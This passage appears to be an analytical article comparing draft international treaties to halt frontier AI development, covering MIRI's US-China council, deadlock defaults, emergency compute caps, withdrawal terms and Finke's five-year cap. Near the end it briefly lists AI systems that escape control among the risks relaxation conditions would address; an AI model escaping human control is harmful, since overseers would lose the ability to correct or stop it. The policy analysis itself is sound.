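MIRI's draft has the most detailed provisions. The agreement has unlimited duration. An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, governs it by consensus, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council may never have other members. A conference of all the parties reviews the agreement every three years, but only the council can amend it. The result of a disagreement between the two governments depends on what they are deciding.

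| Decision in MIRI's draft | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Amending the agreement, for example to end the halt | The agreement continues unchanged |
| Keeping an emergency tightening of a limit beyond 30 days | The tightening lapses |
| Approving a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The run does not start |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | No inspection takes place |

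Most of these defaults favour caution, which fits Scher and colleagues' view that a mistaken lapse could end humanity, but the emergency default does not. The head of the agreement's technical body can lower a training cap immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either government can block approval. Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions, and the 30-day limit guards against this. However, it would also end a necessary tightening if one government objected. The article does not expressly prevent the official from reissuing the change on the 31st day, so negotiators would have to decide whether to allow that.

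The official who can act in an emergency serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council appoints the successor. The article provides no stand-in if the two governments cannot agree on a successor. A deadlock over an appointment could therefore also remove the power to tighten limits quickly.

That power matters because a fixed cap allows more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for the three years between reviews, a developer working at the cap could build a system that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms for this reason. If those restrictions failed, a deadlocked review would leave the cap in place while it gave less and less protection.

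Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting the halt: a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue their designers' aims, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. These suggestions are for world leaders and do not bind the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they want an agreement that could last for decades in case the problem proves hard. Governments could end it early if they came to think a shorter halt was enough. This argument from option value depends on two rival powers both consenting to end the halt.

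Some readers objected that the draft has no exit plan. A related worry is that the world might pause for 30 years and then develop AI too fast. A commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong post announcing the draft, replied that anyone able to choose a slow pace now could still choose one later, unless the situation had changed in the meantime. Over 30 years, the situation would almost certainly change.

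A government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. Even after it leaves, other governments may act against it, by force as a last resort, if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Leaving therefore does not free it from the central prohibition. Finke proposes only four months' notice and no duty to give up chips. He wants members to be able to respond in time if a country outside the agreement starts building a giant data centre, and the fastest such project so far took about four months.

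Finke recommends a five-year cap on computing, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions, because Finke fears that an organisation acting alone might set them too loosely or too strictly. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the cap for two more years or to end it. Finke does not specify what happens if they cannot agree on that either, but the cap would presumably lapse when its five-year term ends, even if every party wanted to keep some version of it.
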